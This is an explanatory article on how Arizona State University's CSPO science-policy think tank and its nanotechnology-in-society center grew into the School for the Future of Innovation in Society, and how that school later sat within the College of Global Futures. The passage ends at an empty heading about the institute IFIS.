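# The School for the Future of Innovation in Society and the think tank CSPO in Arizona State University's reorganization

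## Where did the School for the Future of Innovation in Society come from?

The School for the Future of Innovation in Society (SFIS) is an academic unit of Arizona State University (ASU), a large public university whose main campus is in Tempe, near Phoenix. It opened in July 2015. Its faculty teach and study how innovation and society shape each other, including who gains from a new technology and who gets a say in its development.

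The School for the Future of Innovation in Society (SFIS) grew out of the Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes (CSPO), a science policy think tank that came to ASU in 2004 and acquired researchers, a large federal grant and degree programs there. The school's *2015–2016 Annual Report* (2016) includes a timeline of this history titled "Evolution: CSPO to SFIS". ASU and people who worked there wrote most of the record of those years, so the motives described in it are largely the founders' own accounts.

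### A think tank about outcomes

CSPO began with a criticism of how the United States judged its spending on science. Daniel Sarewitz was working on Capitol Hill in the 1990s when Michael Crow came to testify before Congress. Sarewitz recalled in ASU News' *Consortium for Science, Policy & Outcomes celebrates 25 years* that Crow argued that how the country organized the institutions that spent the money mattered more than the amount. Crow had a doctorate in public administration with a focus on science and technology policy, and was executive vice provost of Columbia University from 1998 to 2002, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2024).

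In 1999 Crow founded the Center for Science, Policy and Outcomes, with Sarewitz as director. Arizona State University's faculty profile *Daniel Sarewitz* gives the same date. The center belonged to Columbia, though the school's timeline places its founding in Washington, DC.

Sarewitz criticized US science policy as "entirely input driven". Inputs here are the amounts of money that Congress gives an agency and the agency gives a university. A government that counts only inputs can report a bigger research budget without asking whether anyone is healthier for it. Sarewitz wanted to know how a country's organization of research affects who benefits, and why know-how advances quickly on some human problems and hardly at all on others. Crow said that the key word in the center's name was "outcomes".

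"Entirely" is an advocate's overstatement, since Congress had previously had an Office of Technology Assessment that studied the likely effects of new technologies. Crow consulted for it in 1987 and 1988. Congress closed the office in 1995, so the gap the founders described was wider when they started than it had been ten years before.

### The move to Arizona

Crow became president of ASU in 2002, and CSPO moved there two years later. In January 2004, Hammersmith (2004) reported in *ASU gains science policy think tank* that Crow had lured the center from Columbia and that Sarewitz would arrive in April. It was still unclear how many of the staff would also move. When CSPO moved, the "Center" in its name became "Consortium".

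Crow had much larger plans for the university, under the name "New American University". ASU's charter sums up its commitments as access, excellence and impact, meaning that a public university should admit students widely, do strong research and answer for its effect on the communities around it. Most important for CSPO, Crow treated the structure of the university as something to design and, if necessary, redesign. The president's *Curriculum Vitae* lists "knowledge enterprise design" as the first research field. By early 2004 ASU had launched the Biodesign Institute, a bioscience research institute, and a School of Life Sciences. By 2010 it also had schools of Sustainability, of Social Transformation, and of Human Evolution and Social Change, named for subjects or problems rather than traditional disciplines.

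*A New Era*, an editor's note in *Issues in Science and Technology* after Crow's first decade, counted ASU among the fastest growing and most innovative universities in the country. The praise came from a partner, since the same note announced that ASU was becoming a co-publisher of the journal, with CSPO leading ASU's part and Sarewitz taking over as editor.

### The nanotechnology center

CSPO's largest project at ASU concerned nanotechnology, which manipulates atoms and molecules to make new materials and devices. In October 2005 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $6.2 million over five years for a Center for Nanotechnology in Society at ASU (CNS-ASU). Physics Today's *NSF centers to study societal impact of nanotechnology* reported a total of $14.3 million for the new network of projects, including $5 million for a sister center at the University of California, Santa Barbara.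 In ASU's announcement, *Scientists to assess societal implications of nanotechnology* (2005), Sarewitz called the center a chance for the social sciences and humanities to try "a new model of cooperation" with the natural sciences and engineering. CSPO ran the center jointly with the Biodesign Institute, and research groups at several other universities took part.

David Guston, a political scientist, led the center, which was CSPO's biggest grant. He had been a visiting scholar at CSPO when it was at Columbia, and he moved from Rutgers University to ASU in January 2005. His curriculum vitae lists him as director of CNS-ASU from October 2005 to September 2016 and also as co-director of CSPO from July 2008.

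The center worked within the broader idea of responsible innovation, the view that people should examine and steer a new technology's social aims and effects while they are still developing it. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal nanotechnology research program, already had "responsible development" as one of its four goals, and the law behind the program provided for public discussion and for research on ethical and social concerns.

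CNS-ASU called its own approach anticipatory governance. The Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University's *Annual Report for the Period October 1, 2009 to September 30, 2010* (2010) defines this as a broad capacity, spread through society, to gather and interpret information and so manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". It has three components:

- foresight about where a technology might lead;
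- engagement with the public;
- integration of social science into laboratory research.

The research methods came from a 2002 article by Guston and Sarewitz on "real-time technology assessment". Center researchers tracked publications and patents, polled scientists and the public, and held discussions of possible futures. They also studied whether any of this changed how the scientists thought about their work.

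All such work faces an objection from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who argued in 1962 that science advances by unpredictable steps, that its practical consequences are doubly unpredictable, and that anyone who tries to steer it can only damage it. Guston (2012), in *The Pumpkin or the Tiger?*, replied with the case of Frederick Soddy, a pioneer of radioactivity research. In 1914, when nobody knew how to release the energy of the atom, Soddy warned students that research could serve evil as well as good and recommended H. G. Wells's novel about atomic war to them. Guston treats this as preparation rather than prediction, and argues that preparation requires only that an outcome be plausible. In his analogy, someone working on a jigsaw who has turned up enough orange and black pieces should ask what to do if the picture is a tiger.

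The reply counters Polanyi's strong claim that thinking ahead is nonsensical, but it is weaker evidence that thinking ahead does much good. Guston concedes that Soddy convinced neither the wider public nor scientists like Polanyi, and a case picked with hindsight cannot show how many equally plausible warnings came to nothing.

### Foresight, engagement and integration in practice

As part of its foresight work, the center wrote short scenes about nanotechnology products that did not yet exist, checked them for plausibility and put them on a website called NanoFutures, where experts and lay readers could comment and add to them. The scenes gave people something specific to argue about. Discussions of making fuel from sunlight raised water and land use, and the possibility that new energy technologies would deepen existing inequities, as key issues in how the public understood those technologies.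 *Researching the future*, a later article on genome editing, also describes scenarios in anticipatory governance as a tool for critical reflection, not prediction.

The center's main experiment in engagement was the National Citizens' Technology Forum of March 2008. It was a participatory technology assessment, an organized discussion in which members of the public weigh a technology or policy and report their views to decision makers. The topic was human enhancement, the use of nanotechnology and related fields to extend abilities such as memory or strength. *National Citizens' Technology Forum* (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008) describes how organizers chose 74 people at six sites from New Hampshire to California and sent them a 61-page briefing that experts had checked. The participants, who were each paid $500, met for a weekend, held nine two-hour online sessions with specialists and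 people from the other sites, and then met for a second weekend to write recommendations that everyone at their site could accept.

All six groups doubted that regulation of these technologies would be effective, and five of the six wanted to fund treating disease before enhancing healthy people. Discussion also made participants more cautious. The share who were at least somewhat certain that the benefits of enhancement would exceed the risks fell from 82% to 66%, a shift of roughly a dozen people in a group of 74. Hamlett and colleagues note that participants were somewhat more liberal and more educated than the country as a whole.

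The larger difficulty was that the American forum had no official body to pass its recommendations to policy makers. The organizers had adapted the Danish consensus conference, in which a technology board attached to parliament passes the citizens' conclusions on to it. *The U.S. National Citizens’ Technology Forum on Human Enhancement*, a book chapter on the event, finds no formal or direct link between the forum's results and policy makers' decisions, although participants had joined on the understanding that they were writing for policy makers.

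Integration meant putting social researchers inside laboratories. In 2009 NSF gave Guston and Erik Fisher, an assistant professor of political science at ASU, $540,000 for a project called STIR (Socio-Technical Integration Research). A year later its researchers were working in 20 laboratories around the world, where they observed and interviewed scientists and led them through structured exercises about decisions they were making. *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, a later study that used the method, describes three steps. Assumptions about society or ethics first influence the research unnoticed, then the scientist becomes aware of them, and after that the scientist may deliberately change the work. The Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University reported in 2010 that these exchanges tended to raise awareness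 and sometimes changed practice, although some of its evidence was still in unpublished manuscripts.

The center also studied CSPO's original question about outcomes, using a method called public value mapping. The researcher starts with the benefits that officials claim for a line of research, then looks for points where those benefits would fail to reach people. Catherine Slade, a postdoctoral researcher, applied the method to cancer treatments based on nanotechnology. New treatments must pass through clinical trials, but minority patients' participation in trials was declining, and low-income minority patients tended to get their care in places where few doctors took part in trials. Slade concluded that the new treatments were unlikely to narrow racial gaps in cancer survival, a problem that a tally of research spending would not have revealed.

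NSF renewed the center in October 2010. The agency's text, reprinted in Flinn Foundation's *NSF renews Centers for Nanotechnology in Society* (2010), gives the sum as $6,507,000 over five years. ASU News' *ASU awarded $6.5M to study nanotechnology, society* describes a new line of work on nanotechnology in cities and quotes Guston on the open question of "how far anticipatory governance can take us". The center was large for its field but very small compared with the science it was meant to influence. Guston estimated in 2012 that social and ethical research made up less than one percent of federal spending on nanotechnology.

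### How the think tank acquired students

Unlike a think tank, CNS-ASU needed students, because one of its four stated missions was to train a community of scholars. A planning workshop produced the slogan "Train, baby, train". By 2010 the center had contributed to 36 student theses and based 17 new courses on its research.

CSPO had meanwhile begun to create degrees, and in 2008 it led the creation of a PhD program in Human and Social Dimensions of Science and Technology (HSD), which examines how social organization and governance interact with science and technology. The program and the grant helped each other. The center's 2010 report lists six HSD students among its graduate researchers, and about half the students in two HSD cohorts either had center funding or took a large part in its activities.

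A Master of Science and Technology Policy followed in 2009. It was an accelerated professional degree for people heading into government, nonprofits or companies. The center's list of researchers for the next year included two students of science and technology policy.

At about the same time, Gary Grossman and Mary Jane Parmentier joined CSPO from the faculty of Global Technology and Development, a master's program on technology's role in economic and social development. CSPO had created HSD and the policy master's itself, but this program had developed elsewhere in the university. Grossman and Parmentier's experience of it broadened CSPO's teaching, and the program became part of the new school in 2015.

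By the early 2010s CSPO was doing much of what an academic department does, but it was still a research center inside the College of Liberal Arts and Sciences. A few people held posts in CSPO itself, but many of the senior faculty had their professorships in other units. Guston, for example, had his in politics and global studies, and Jameson Wetmore, who was hired around 2006, had his in human evolution and social change. CSPO's largest source of money was temporary, because NSF had renewed CNS-ASU for a fixed term.

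Both facts would have been reasons to want a permanent academic home, though neither proves what motivated President Crow. According to the School for the Future of Innovation in Society, he opened discussion of a new school in 2014.

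## What did ASU create in 2015, and what happened to the units it drew on?

The new school was not part of any college. In Arizona State University's *Proposal to Make Changes in an Academic Unit*, Guston, then still co-director of CSPO, asked for a free-standing unit that would report directly to the provost, the university's chief academic officer. The change would move CSPO's teaching out of the College of Liberal Arts and Sciences. It would also give the group tenure lines, which are professorships that are or can become permanent and which a think tank does not have. Guston told 3D InCites, a technology news site, that Crow decided in 2014 to create a school with tenure lines, whose holders would run master's and doctoral programs.

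Guston wrote that the school would need no new state money, only reallocated resources. The same document includes a plan to hire 17 more faculty and 20 more staff over the following few years, so the university would be reallocating a lot. At that point, CSPO had 15 graduate research assistants and no teaching assistants.

### Programs and students

The school began teaching in fall 2015, with Guston as founding director. Its four graduate programs and graduate certificate in responsible innovation were all older than the school. The launch announcement, Consortium for Science, Policy & Outcomes' *New school explores how we can best make the future we want* (2015), reported 154 graduate students, while the program figures in the School for the Future of Innovation in Society's *SFIS Annual Report 2015-2016* add up to 153. The table compares the program figures with the rough enrollment Guston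 gave in the proposal.

| Program | Home before 2015 | Students when proposed | Students in 2015–16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Technology and Development (master's) | School of Letters and Sciences | 76 | 104 |
| Human and Social Dimensions of Science and Technology (PhD) | School of Life Sciences | 27 | 26 |
| Applied Ethics (master's) | School of Letters and Sciences | 17 | 11 |
| Science and Technology Policy (master's) | College of Liberal Arts and Sciences | 15 | 10 |
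| Responsible innovation (certificate) | College of Liberal Arts and Sciences | 3 | 2 |

About two-thirds of the students were in Global Technology and Development, a program that CSPO had not created. It had one cohort on campus and another entirely online. Lecturers from the Technical University of Ambato, in Ecuador, also began at ASU in the program, on scholarships through a project that Ecuador's government supported.

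This program seems to account for all of the school's early growth. Its enrollment rose by 28, while the other programs together lost 13. The science and technology policy degree, which CSPO designed, shrank by a third, although Guston had hoped it would reach 20 to 25 students within three years. Most students in the school, CSPO's successor, were studying technology and international development.

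Faculty spent much of the first year designing undergraduate degrees. Jameson Wetmore led the work, which produced 19 new courses. The University Senate approved a bachelor of arts in Innovation in Society in February 2016. According to *Senate Motion #2016-26* (2016), students in the program would learn qualitative methods for investigating how science and technology have shaped and reflected social values. A parallel bachelor of science required competence in a scientific, engineering or quantitative social science field. Both degrees started in fall 2016, along with a minor and an undergraduate certificate.

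Two students completed bachelor's degrees at the School for the Future of Innovation in Society in fall 2017, and twelve more did so the next spring, according to the school's *Annual Report 2017–18*. To finish that quickly, they must have started college in another major or at another institution. Arizona Baskin, one of the first two, had left electrical engineering because "the emphasis was on the technology more than the people".

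### The first faculty

Most of the school's first instructors had connections with CSPO, according to *New Arizona State 'Future of Innovation' School Wants Students* (2015) in the trade publication Campus Technology. The proposal named 17 faculty members, each at 50 percent participation. Guston's professorship moved from politics and global studies to the new school.

The largest group of newcomers came from the University of Michigan's Risk Science Center. Its director, Andrew Maynard, came to run a Risk Innovation Lab at ASU, and two colleagues, Diana Bowman and Michael Bennett, also moved to ASU. Maynard said in ASU News' *New ASU school to take more holistic look at innovation* that people tend to think of risk only in terms of whether a technology works, but that how people think about an innovation matters just as much to its success.

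Other new faculty included Lekelia "Kiki" Jenkins, who studies how people invent and adopt marine conservation technology, and Jennifer Richter, who had studied a nuclear waste site in New Mexico. Several hires had joint appointments, including Bowman with the law school and Richter with the School of Social Transformation. By 2016 the school had 38 faculty members with training in 33 fields.

### A school and an institute

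ASU paired the school with the Institute for the Future of Innovation in Society (IFIS). The school would appoint faculty and teach, while the institute would house research centers and use them to spread the idea of responsible innovation through the university and beyond.

A planned center on engineering, policy and society suggests why ASU might want both a school and an institute. The school was about to share three new professors with an engineering school and expected to make more such hires. The center would give those professors a place to work with engineers from outside the school on subjects such as infrastructure and humanitarian engineering. An institute could include those engineers without moving their jobs into the school.

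The separation was less clear in practice. A year after opening, the School for the Future of Innovation in Society was still planning to consolidate its research in IFIS "in the coming year", and it said the institute had inherited its research and outreach mission from CSPO. The two organizations also shared a leader. Guston's curriculum vitae lists him as interim co-director of IFIS from July 2015 to June 2020, while he co-directed CSPO and directed the school. He also directed CNS-ASU until September 2016, so for the first 15 months he was director or co-director of all four organizations, and decisions about which of them should house a project did not have to be negotiated between rival heads.

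### Did ASU fold CSPO into the school?

Some of ASU's wording suggests that CSPO became the school. In the school's first annual report, a timeline presents the school's history as an evolution from CSPO, and a chart counts the alumni of "SFIS (formerly CSPO) academic programs". Guston told ASU News in 2015 that the school would turn what CSPO did as a research center into a larger operation with degrees.

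Guston's proposal listed ten support staff for the school, nine of them at 100 percent. Four of the ten had CSPO in their job titles. Lori Hidinger, CSPO's managing director since 2004, took on the same role for the school and guided the other staff and faculty through the change.

The proposal kept CSPO as an organization separate from the school. Guston entered "None" under units to be disestablished, and elsewhere he wrote that the school would have a "close relationship" with both IFIS and CSPO. The launch announcement likewise says that CSPO "will continue to have a close affiliation with the school" and will go on hosting research, with Guston and Sarewitz as co-directors.

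The Washington office also continued. Its associate director, Mahmud Farooque, ran seminars on science policy there and coordinated a network for public participation in technology assessment. The proposal listed both Farooque and the office's administrative assistant as full-time school staff, and the school's 2016 staff list still labeled them "CSPO-DC".

The School for the Future of Innovation in Society had good reason to keep CSPO visible under its own name, because it wanted to maintain the think tank's ranking. CSPO reported in its *CSPO News Announcements* that an index for 2015 had placed it tenth among the world's science and technology think tanks and first among those based at US universities. The school's *SFIS Mission Brochure 2017* (2017) lists keeping CSPO in that top ten as one of the school's goals for the decade to 2025.

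CSPO also continued to run projects. In 2017–18, with money from the Kettering Foundation, Sarewitz and Farooque used its method of participatory technology assessment to study what the public wanted from driverless vehicles. They produced guidelines that communities could use to bring their views into decisions about the technology. Both men were by then on the school's faculty, and the school described the project in its annual report.

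"Folded into" is therefore accurate for CSPO's teaching and most of its staff, but not for CSPO as a research organization. It kept its name, directors and Washington office, but relied on people who also belonged to the school. ASU's descriptions of the arrangement changed. In 2016 the school planned to make CSPO's Washington office one of the centers in IFIS, and in a brochure a year later it called CSPO as a whole "the research core of SFIS".

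### The doctoral program and the nanotechnology center

The PhD program in Human and Social Dimensions of Science and Technology had the simplest move. CSPO had led its creation, but it was formally part of the School of Life Sciences. It moved to the new school with the same name, about the same number of students and Clark Miller still in charge.

CNS-ASU could not move in that way because it depended on an NSF grant that was about to end. Its eleventh and last year of funding was 2015–16. In May 2016 it held a gala in Tempe to review its work, and more than 100 people came from nearly 50 institutions in ten countries.

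Other centers in IFIS were meant to take up much of CNS-ASU's agenda. The School for the Future of Innovation in Society named two of them, a Center for Engagement and Training in Science and Society (CENTSS) and a Center for the Study of the Future. It also listed CNS-ASU among the institute's core centers, so the school had perhaps not yet decided whether to keep the name.

The three parts of anticipatory governance were separated. Cynthia Selin, who had led CNS-ASU's research on anticipation and deliberation, became head of the futures center, which took over foresight. Public engagement continued in CSPO's forums and in work with museums. Erik Fisher continued integration, which did not get a center, through a new project about cities, with Richter as a co-investigator and a $250,000 NSF award.

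Some work on nanotechnology itself also continued. Wetmore became the national coordinator for research on social and ethical implications in a network of nanotechnology facilities at 16 university sites.

### From nanotechnology to museum education

The partnership with museums is the best documented case of work that outlived its original grant. In 2005, NSF first funded CNS-ASU and also began funding the Nanoscale Informal Science Education Network, a group of museums and researchers who wanted to teach the public about nanotechnology outside school. NSF spent about $41.7 million on the network up to February 2017. Two of the network's leaders, Rae Ostman and Paul Martin, first worked with ASU through these two projects.

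CSPO then planned a center, CENTSS, to build on the connection. The consortium's *Center for Engagement & Training in Science & Society* describes how it would sit inside CSPO beside CNS-ASU. CENTSS had eight core programs, including museum education, citizen science, journalism, ethics and participatory technology assessment. Its co-directors, Ira Bennett and Wetmore, both held senior posts in CNS-ASU. Ostman joined the ASU faculty in 2014 and from 2015 was also director of special projects at the Science Museum of Minnesota.

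By January 2016 CENTSS was an affiliate of the new school. Its staff developed kits of hands-on activities that museum educators could use to start conversations with passersby. In ASU News' *ASU strengthens STEM education 'ecosystem' through museum initiatives* (2016), Bennett said that educators should do more than supply information and should help visitors "grapple with how their values relate to different technological developments". The kits continued CNS-ASU's earlier interest in public engagement, but in a format that took a few minutes at a table instead of two weekends of deliberation.

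The method did not depend on nanotechnology. NASA was already funding a version about Earth and space science, with plans for four toolkits, distributed annually to 250 museums, and a small exhibition for 50 museums. As the NSF money ran out, Ostman led the network's rebranding as the National Informal STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) Education Network, which let it keep the short name NISE Net.

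In 2017, according to Ostman's curriculum vitae, Ostman became director of the network, the NASA project's award of about $15.8 million moved from the Science Museum of Minnesota to ASU, and the Center for Innovation in Informal STEM Learning began work. Martin, formerly a senior vice president at the museum, came to ASU and became co-director of the center with Ostman. The school counted 3.75 million participants in the network's Earth and space activities in 2017–18.

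The school deserves only part of the credit for this. The museums had built their network before the school existed, and NASA awarded the money to a museum first. ASU offered a permanent base and colleagues who wanted to talk to the public about the place of technology in society. Ostman said the museum people had been "lucky" to find a group at ASU who were excited about what could happen in museums.

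The new center was also narrower than CENTSS. It concentrated on informal learning, the first of the eight programs, while participatory technology assessment stayed with CSPO.

### Centers planned and centers launched

In 2016 Guston's school expected IFIS to have "a dozen or more research centers". It named eleven. Seven were to form the core:

- CNS-ASU
- CSPO's Washington office
- CENTSS
- the Center for the Study of the Future
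- Maynard's Risk Innovation Lab
- the Center for Energy and Society
- the Center for Science and the Imagination

Four more were to follow, on engineering and policy, health research and policy, innovation and development, and innovation policy in Arizona.

Two years later the School for the Future of Innovation in Society announced that the institute had launched five new centers, including the museum center. Miller directed the Center for Energy and Society, and Selin directed the Center for the Study of Futures, whose name had previously used the singular "Future." Netra Chhetri directed a Center for Innovation and Development in Society, which was to work closely with a new PhD program in Innovation in Global Development. The fifth, the Center for Smart Cities and Regions, had not been on the 2016 list.

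Comparing five with a dozen exaggerates the shortfall, because several organizations on the first list already existed and didn't need to be launched. But not all five were entirely new. Miller was already listed as director of the Center for Energy and Society in the school's first annual report, and the museum center continued work that CENTSS had been doing.

The clearest gaps were the centers on engineering, health and Arizona, none of which was among the five. The school's 2017 brochure still listed the engineering and Arizona centers among those to create by 2025. The institute had grown fastest where ASU already had a research group, and its choice of subjects reflected the faculty's existing work more than the plan.

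### Judging people from forty disciplines

By 2018 the school had about 50 faculty members, about a third of whom also belonged to other units. Guston counted about 40 PhD disciplines among them, plus six kinds of preparation other than a PhD. In 2016 Miller, then associate director for faculty, called the school "a unique experiment in the redesign of higher education" and said it had sought out people from across the intellectual spectrum.

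The mixture of faculty traditions complicated annual evaluations, promotion and tenure. In an ordinary department, colleagues who assess a candidate for tenure roughly agree on which journals matter, how many articles or books to expect and how large a grant should be. Guston wrote in the 2017–18 annual report that faculty from different traditions, "or even none at all", bring different expectations to their own performance and to that of their colleagues.

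Laura Hosman, an associate professor, ran a project that had put solar-powered digital libraries into eight countries without reliable internet access. Jenkins researched fishing technology and also choreographed and performed a dance about the dangers facing sea turtles. Bowman, a legal scholar, won a Carnegie fellowship to study the ethics of reproductive technology. A committee that included a political scientist, a geologist and an engineer would have to judge the value of all this work, and a professor with a joint appointment might also have to satisfy a second set of colleagues.

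Guston called all this "a bit more difficult" but added that the school was a fun place to work. He did not describe a remedy. His comments appeared in an annual report that ends with a request for donations, an unlikely place to discuss a tenure case that went badly, so the difficulty may have been greater than he made it sound.

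## Where have the school and the consortium sat since 2020?

SFIS was outside any college for five years, until ASU made it one of three schools in the new College of Global Futures in July 2020. The college is part of the Julie Ann Wrigley Global Futures Laboratory, which is concerned mainly with keeping the planet habitable. CSPO also joined the laboratory, but on the research side, so the think tank and the school that grew out of it are now in different branches of the same organization.

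### The laboratory and its parts

The laboratory is closer to a division of the university than to a place where people run experiments. Its staff call it "a prototype of a university within a university" in Global Futures Laboratory's *How we work*. Peter Schlosser, an Earth scientist who came to ASU from Columbia University, leads it as a vice president and vice provost. At its launch, according to ASU News' *ASU launches Julie Ann Wrigley Global Futures Laboratory with audacious goal* (2020), it had three main parts:

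- the College of Global Futures, which teaches;
- the Global Institute of Sustainability and Innovation, which does research;
- the Rob and Melani Walton Sustainability Solutions Service, a practice arm that works on problems such as waste.

ASU assembled most of this from units it already had. The institute opened in 2004 with a grant from Julie Ann Wrigley, for whom the laboratory is named, and the School of Sustainability followed within three years. The solutions service dates to a 2012 investment by the Walton Family Foundation. Of the college's first three schools, only the School of Complex Adaptive Systems was new.

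ASU established the Global Futures Laboratory in 2019, according to ASU News' *Like a medical center for the planet* (2022), and the laboratory also counts its work from that year. ASU's *Christopher Boone to step down as dean of the College of Global* dates the college's launch to July 2020. Crow (2020) told the university in *Updates from President Crow* that the laboratory's official launch was on September 9. SFIS had therefore been in its new college for about two months when ASU presented the whole structure to the public.

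Crow described the laboratory as the outcome of a "16-year effort" to establish the three schools. That is true of sustainability, which had an institute at ASU from 2004, but it fits SFIS poorly. CSPO also came to ASU in 2004, but Crow only opened discussion of a school in 2014, and the founders' accounts of CSPO's early years concern science policy rather than the health of the planet. ASU seems to have put together the 16-year history afterwards to connect units with separate origins.

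### Why ASU built it

ASU's case began with the links between environmental problems. Energy use changes the climate, which changes the water cycle, which affects food and then health, and no single discipline covers the whole chain. Over the previous century, governments had built large laboratories for defense, energy research and computing. Crow said that ASU wanted something "on the scale of a national laboratory" but devoted to "positive global futures". He also called it "a medical school for the Earth". The launch announcement said that ordinary academic work was often too slow to have the impact needed.

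Most of this explains why a university might want a large environmental organization, but not why a school about innovation should be in one. ASU gave no separate reason in the announcement for ending the school's independence. Schlosser came closest to giving one, with an example about energy. Replacing fossil fuels requires new technology that people will accept, and Schlosser argued that they will accept it only if it is affordable and just. Whether people accept a technology, and who pays for it, are questions that SFIS was set up to study.

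Schlosser made a related point to ASU News in 2022, saying that "we are not limited by scientific knowledge at this point" but by the difficulty of turning it into action. Sarewitz and Crow had started CSPO in 1999 with a similar complaint about research that does not reach the people it is supposed to help. But CNS-ASU's researchers wanted scientists and the public to stop and consider where a technology might lead, while the laboratory's leaders wanted the university to move faster. The two aims are compatible, but a school that teaches people to question new technologies could clash with an organization that wants to deploy solutions quickly.

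ASU also set a goal of 5,000 students for the college, which had about 1,300 at its launch. The announcement included no deadline for reaching that goal. ASU planned a headquarters for the college in Tempe, costing more than $200 million, which it expected to finish in December 2021 and make a hub for more than 550 faculty and scholars.

### A dean and sister schools

The most direct change for SFIS was to its reporting line. Guston had asked in the original proposal for a school that reported directly to the provost. From 2020, the school reported to the dean of a college within Schlosser's laboratory.

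The college's first dean, Christopher Boone, had been dean of the School of Sustainability, which was older than SFIS, since 2013, and he continued to direct it until October 2021. For more than a year after SFIS joined the college, he ran both the college and one of its three schools. There is no sign that this hurt SFIS, and ASU had already put Guston in charge of several overlapping organizations in 2015.

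The college later gained two more schools. The School of Ocean Futures was established in 2022, with the biological oceanographer Susanne Neuer as its first director. It works with the Bermuda Institute of Ocean Sciences, a long-established research station that is now part of ASU.

In September 2025 the Rob Walton Foundation gave ASU $115 million, the largest donation in the university's history, to establish the fifth school, the Rob Walton School of Conservation Futures. Walton is a former chairman of Walmart and a longtime donor to ASU. ASU News' *$115M gift — the largest ever for ASU — to establish School of Conservation* reported that the university renamed the college the Rob Walton College of Global Futures in recognition. The Global Futures Laboratory's *$115M gift launches new conservation school* (2025) also announced the new school.

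The new school planned to begin with training and certificates for people ranging from high school students to corporate executives, and to add degrees later. ASU announced the school's director in January 2026, in ASU News' *John ‘Jack’ Kittinger named director of ASU’s Rob Walton School of Conservation* (2026). Kittinger had been a senior vice president at Conservation International, an environmental organization on whose board Walton has served. Global Futures Laboratory's *GFL Appendices 2023* (2023), a directory of the laboratory's programs, already listed him as the lead for its partnership with Conservation International.

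Walton's gift is almost nine times the total NSF support for CNS-ASU, which was about $13 million over eleven years. The gift pays for the new school, a chair to lead it, three named professorships and a scholarship fund. ASU did not say whether the professorships and scholarships would be limited to conservation, so SFIS may receive some of the money.

Three of the five schools now focus mainly on the environment, and the School of Complex Adaptive Systems studies how complicated systems behave in nature and society. SFIS is the only one that focuses mainly on innovation. The college's vision, in Rob Walton College of Global Futures' *Mission and vision*, is "a future in which life thrives on a healthy planet". Work on energy or marine technology fits that vision easily, but research on the ethics of reproductive technology, which one SFIS professor won a fellowship to study, fits only if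 the vision is read more broadly.

### Leadership since 2020

SFIS had one director for its first six years and has had two since, both of whom started as interim directors. The table shows how the directors' terms overlapped with those of the college's deans.

| Post | Holders since July 2020 |
|---|---|
| Head of the laboratory | Peter Schlosser |
| Dean of the college | Christopher Boone, to the end of 2021; Peter Schlosser, 2022 to March 2025; Miki Kittilson, since March 2025 |
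| Director of SFIS | David Guston, to June 2021; Kathleen Vogel (interim), 2021–22; Eusebio Scornavacca, interim from fall 2022 and permanent from 2024 |

Guston became an associate vice provost in the laboratory in July 2020 but directed the school for another year, according to his curriculum vitae, ASU's *David H. Guston*. His full title is associate vice provost for discovery, engagement and outcomes. "Discovery" and "engagement" are two of the laboratory's five areas of work, along with learning, solutions and networks, and "outcomes" is the word Crow had singled out in CSPO's name. According to The Trebuchet's *David Guston*, the job carries broad responsibility for areas that include research and public engagement. He also kept his professorship in SFIS.

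Vogel, who studies how intelligence and security organizations produce knowledge, joined the school in fall 2020 as deputy director. When she took over in August 2021, the school was about to have its first external review. The college planned to start looking for a permanent director that fall and have one in place by summer 2022, according to ASU News' *College of Global Futures gains new leadership*.

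In fall 2022 the school got a second interim director, Scornavacca, as ASU News reported in *College of Global Futures welcomes new leaders, faculty*. The laboratory's 2023 directory still listed him as interim. ASU made him permanent in 2024, almost three years after Guston left the post, and did not explain the delay in either announcement. For most of that time, when the school was supposed to be settling into the college, Schlosser was both acting dean and head of the laboratory.

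Scornavacca came from a different background than the school's founders. He trained in mechanical engineering and management, spent much of his career on the business uses of information technology, and ran a center on digital communication and commerce at the University of Baltimore. He is also a professor in ASU's Thunderbird School of Global Management. In ASU News' *College of Global Futures announces new directors*, he said his work had shifted from business results toward what he calls "tech for good".

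Scornavacca said his first priority was to increase the school's impact, which meant "attracting a substantially larger student body", finding more varied funding and working more closely with people outside the school. Guston had also wanted growth, but he wrote at length about what responsible innovation was and how to spread it. Scornavacca talked more about students' careers, which he summed up as a sequence of "purpose, journey, jobs, impact". His emphasis fits the needs of a college that wants 5,000 students, but he was speaking in a magazine-style interview for prospective students, which is not a full account of his plans.

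Kittilson, the dean since March 2025, is a political scientist who studies women's representation in government. She came to the college in 2021 from the School of Politics and Global Studies and was associate dean, then vice dean. ASU News' *Miki Kittilson appointed dean of ASU's College of Global Futures* credits her with leadership in "driving enrollment" while she held those jobs. Before her appointment, the college had gone more than three years without a dean of its own. Rob Walton College of Global Futures' *Leadership*, from 2026, still lists Kittilson as dean and Scornavacca as the school's director.

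SFIS no longer reports directly to the provost, but several of its people have taken posts at the levels above it. Besides Guston in the laboratory, Andrew Maynard of the Risk Innovation Lab was an associate dean of the college by early 2022, and Vogel is now its associate dean for faculty. Lori Hidinger, the former managing director of CSPO and the school, directs the college's fiscal and business operations. People who know the school have a say in hiring and money across the college, which may matter more in practice than the school's place on the organization chart.

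### Where CSPO sits

When Arthur Daemmrich became director of CSPO in 2023, ASU described the consortium as a research unit of the Global Futures Laboratory, based at the university's center in Washington, DC. ASU News' *Arthur Daemmrich named director of Consortium for Science, Policy & Outcomes* does not mention CSPO being part of the school. Daemmrich had directed the Smithsonian Institution's center for the study of invention and taught at Harvard Business School. He told ASU News that he wanted to connect CSPO's work more closely with national decision makers.

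CSPO keeps an address in Tempe, but its leadership is now in Washington, D.C., nearly two decades after Crow brought the think tank to Arizona. Farooque, who was already working in the Washington office in 2015, is still associate director. ASU announced in *CSPO welcomes new deputy director* that Zachary Pirtle, who had worked on science policy and engineering at NASA, was joining the leadership in Washington. Pirtle had studied at ASU, where Guston was a reader of his undergraduate honors thesis in 2006–07.

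CSPO is still connected to the school and the college through its leaders. Daemmrich has an academic appointment in SFIS, and Pirtle is a professor of practice in the college. CSPO also still contributes to teaching. One project in its summer 2026 newsletter, *From the Director*, is a handbook of cases for ASU's master's students in science and technology policy. But the school does not run CSPO, so the school's 2017 description of CSPO as its research core is out of date.

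### What happened to IFIS?

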